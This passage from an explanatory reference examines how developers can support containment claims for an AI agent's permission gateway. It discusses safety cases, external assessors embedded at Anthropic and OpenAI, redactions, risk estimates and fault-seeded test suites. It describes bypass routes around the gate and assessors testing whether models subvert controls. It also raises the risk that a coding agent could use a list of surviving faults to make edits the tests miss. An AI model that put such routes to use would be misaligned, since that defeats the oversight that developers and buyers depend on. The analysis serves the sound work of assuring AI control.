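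Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that the format encourages this, because people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She also found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Searching for defeaters is a sensible response to her first objection, but it doesn't answer the second. It also depends on who does the searching, since a developer who forgot the scheduler when building the gateway may well forget it again when listing doubts.

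### What AI developers have to show

No rule in force for AI developers requires this much detail about a control layer. Several companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to evaluating their models for severe risks and adding protections as the models become more dangerous. The non-profit evaluator METR compares these commitments in a document it last updated in December 2025. The frameworks mainly cover what a model can do and how the company will respond, so a company could follow its framework without listing the routes around its permission gate.

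The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to meet binding legal duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta declined. Signatories must assess several kinds of risk, including loss of control over a model, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. They must also explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

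That last requirement comes close to a safety case with its uncertainties included. But the code requires neither a minimum mutation score nor a map of routes. It also applies only to companies that provide models, so a small company that sells only a gateway isn't covered.

Some developers already let outsiders review their written arguments. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research, and published its original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. That exercise is the most direct test of a control layer among the outside work described here.

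### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so the assessors see the evidence and report their conclusions instead. The journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto publication but can demand redactions in a few categories agreed in advance.

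OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will study whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

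| Arrangement | Team and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | No veto; redactions in set categories, which METR may publicly criticise |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Limited to an agreed scope | May explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about internal-only models |

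Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one of the incentives that critics of the Common Criteria complain about. It will also report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

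Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

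Talking to staff is an important way to find bypass paths. An assessor who reads only the documents for the example system would see a gateway and two tools but miss the scheduler, which the colleague who added it could mention in a minute. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Testing the model cannot show whether they do.

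Redactions are a separate problem because they keep readers from checking conclusions against the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. That report was about the speed of AI research, but evidence for a containment claim could be redacted in the same way. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December. He refused to provide the full report and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

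METR's readers at least know how much is missing. METR had the right to disclose that redactions affected important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Its earlier assessment of AI agents inside four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Without these statements, the two reports would look equally well supported.

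An assessor of a control layer may have good reasons to withhold details, since attackers can use a working bypass until somebody fixes it. The assessor can still publish how many routes it examined, how many flaws it found and whether the developer repaired them.

### How much evidence is enough?

Taken literally, "no bypass path" requires a proof. But a reader that strict must also reject most proofs, because the model they cover may not match the installed software. Some controls also have no specification precise enough for a proof. For example, nobody has defined "harmful command" well enough to prove that a language model always recognises one. These are good reasons for developers to avoid the phrase, but they don't help a buyer decide whether to install the gateway.

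Reliability engineers would rather have a number. A buyer can weigh a residual risk of one in 20,000 against the harm that a failure would cause, which isn't possible with a vague assurance. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 how to get such a number when one of two protections is simple enough that it might be perfect. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 1,000, and there is a 5% chance that the gate behind it has any flaw at all. If the doubts about the two are unrelated, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous action passes both is at most

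> 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

This avoids assuming that the two protections fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment undermined. It doesn't account for attackers, who don't choose actions at random. If the gate does have a flaw and an attacker finds it, the gate offers no protection against that attacker. And if the 5% is a guess about whether the map is complete, the final figure is a guess too, however precise it looks.

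Supporters of safety cases reply that no single proof or number is enough to justify the decision, so a reviewer should judge the whole argument. Of the four approaches, only this one readily accommodates every kind of evidence, since a proof can support one claim, a failure rate another and an attack record a third. It is also the easiest to do badly. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed despite going through review, and a reviewer with little time or limited access can miss a weak step in a long argument. When the assessor can't publish the evidence, everyone else has to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the developer's.

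A more modest standard would require a frozen test suite, a challenge set written by outsiders, and a published list of the faults the suite missed. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* argues that the resulting score is falsifiable, drops visibly if someone weakens the suite, and is easy to recompute after a change. A small company can afford this process, and a buyer can understand the result without reading the code.

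Small challenge sets give imprecise scores. If a suite catches 14 of 20 faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind could be from about 46% to 88%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Both ranges assume that the faults are a random sample.

Publishing the surviving faults also carries a risk, because a coding agent that can edit the gateway's source code could use the list to find changes that the tests won't detect. The developer should therefore repair the tests before publishing the list, and require a person to approve changes to the gateway. An outside attacker learns little from the list, since a surviving fault shows a gap in the tests rather than a flaw in the product.

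The more basic limitation is that a challenge set measures the test suite rather than the system the containment claim describes. The proposal is a workable minimum only if the developer also lists the routes using a source other than the gateway's own code, such as the operating system's record of who can write to the disk, and tries a forbidden action through each one. With that addition, it is the most reasonable demand of an ordinary developer today. A company whose agents could do serious harm should also supply a reviewed safety case, with a proof of the gate's decisions where the rules are precise enough to allow one.

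Developers can also claim less, which makes the evidence easier to supply. The table lists possible claims about the example gateway and the evidence each one needs. It is this reference's own synthesis, and no standard prescribes it. Six passing tests support only the claim in the top row, with "six" in place of "200".

| Wording of the claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
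| "These 200 cases were blocked" | The 200 inputs, a check of the disk after each, and hashes of the tested code and settings | Every other case |
| "Our tests catch most faults in the gateway" | A suite frozen before outsiders wrote the faults, its score, and a list of all survivors | Kinds of fault that nobody planted, and routes that avoid the gateway |
| "In ordinary use, fewer than one forbidden write in 1,000 succeeds" | About 3,000 forbidden writes sampled from real use, with no successes and an independent oracle | Deliberate attacks, and changes in how agents work |
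| "This attacker did not get out" | The attacker's identity, knowledge, time, budget and number of attempts, with an expiry date | Stronger or more patient attackers |
| "The gateway allows a call only if every file it lists is in the workspace" | A machine-checked proof with its own definition of "in the workspace" | Files that `write_targets` fails to list, and calls that never reach the gateway |
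| "No listed route avoids the check" | The list, a search of the map with the gateway removed, and a forbidden write through each route on the live system | Routes missing from the list |
| "We know of no route on this installation that avoids the check" | The evidence for the listed routes, a list built from disk permissions, an outsider's search for more, and new checks after every change | Routes that both searches missed, and flaws in the operating system or hardware |
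| "No route exists" | A proof that covers every program, the operating system and the hardware, and evidence that the installed system matches it exactly | Any false assumption; for an agent with ordinary tools, the developer should choose a narrower claim |
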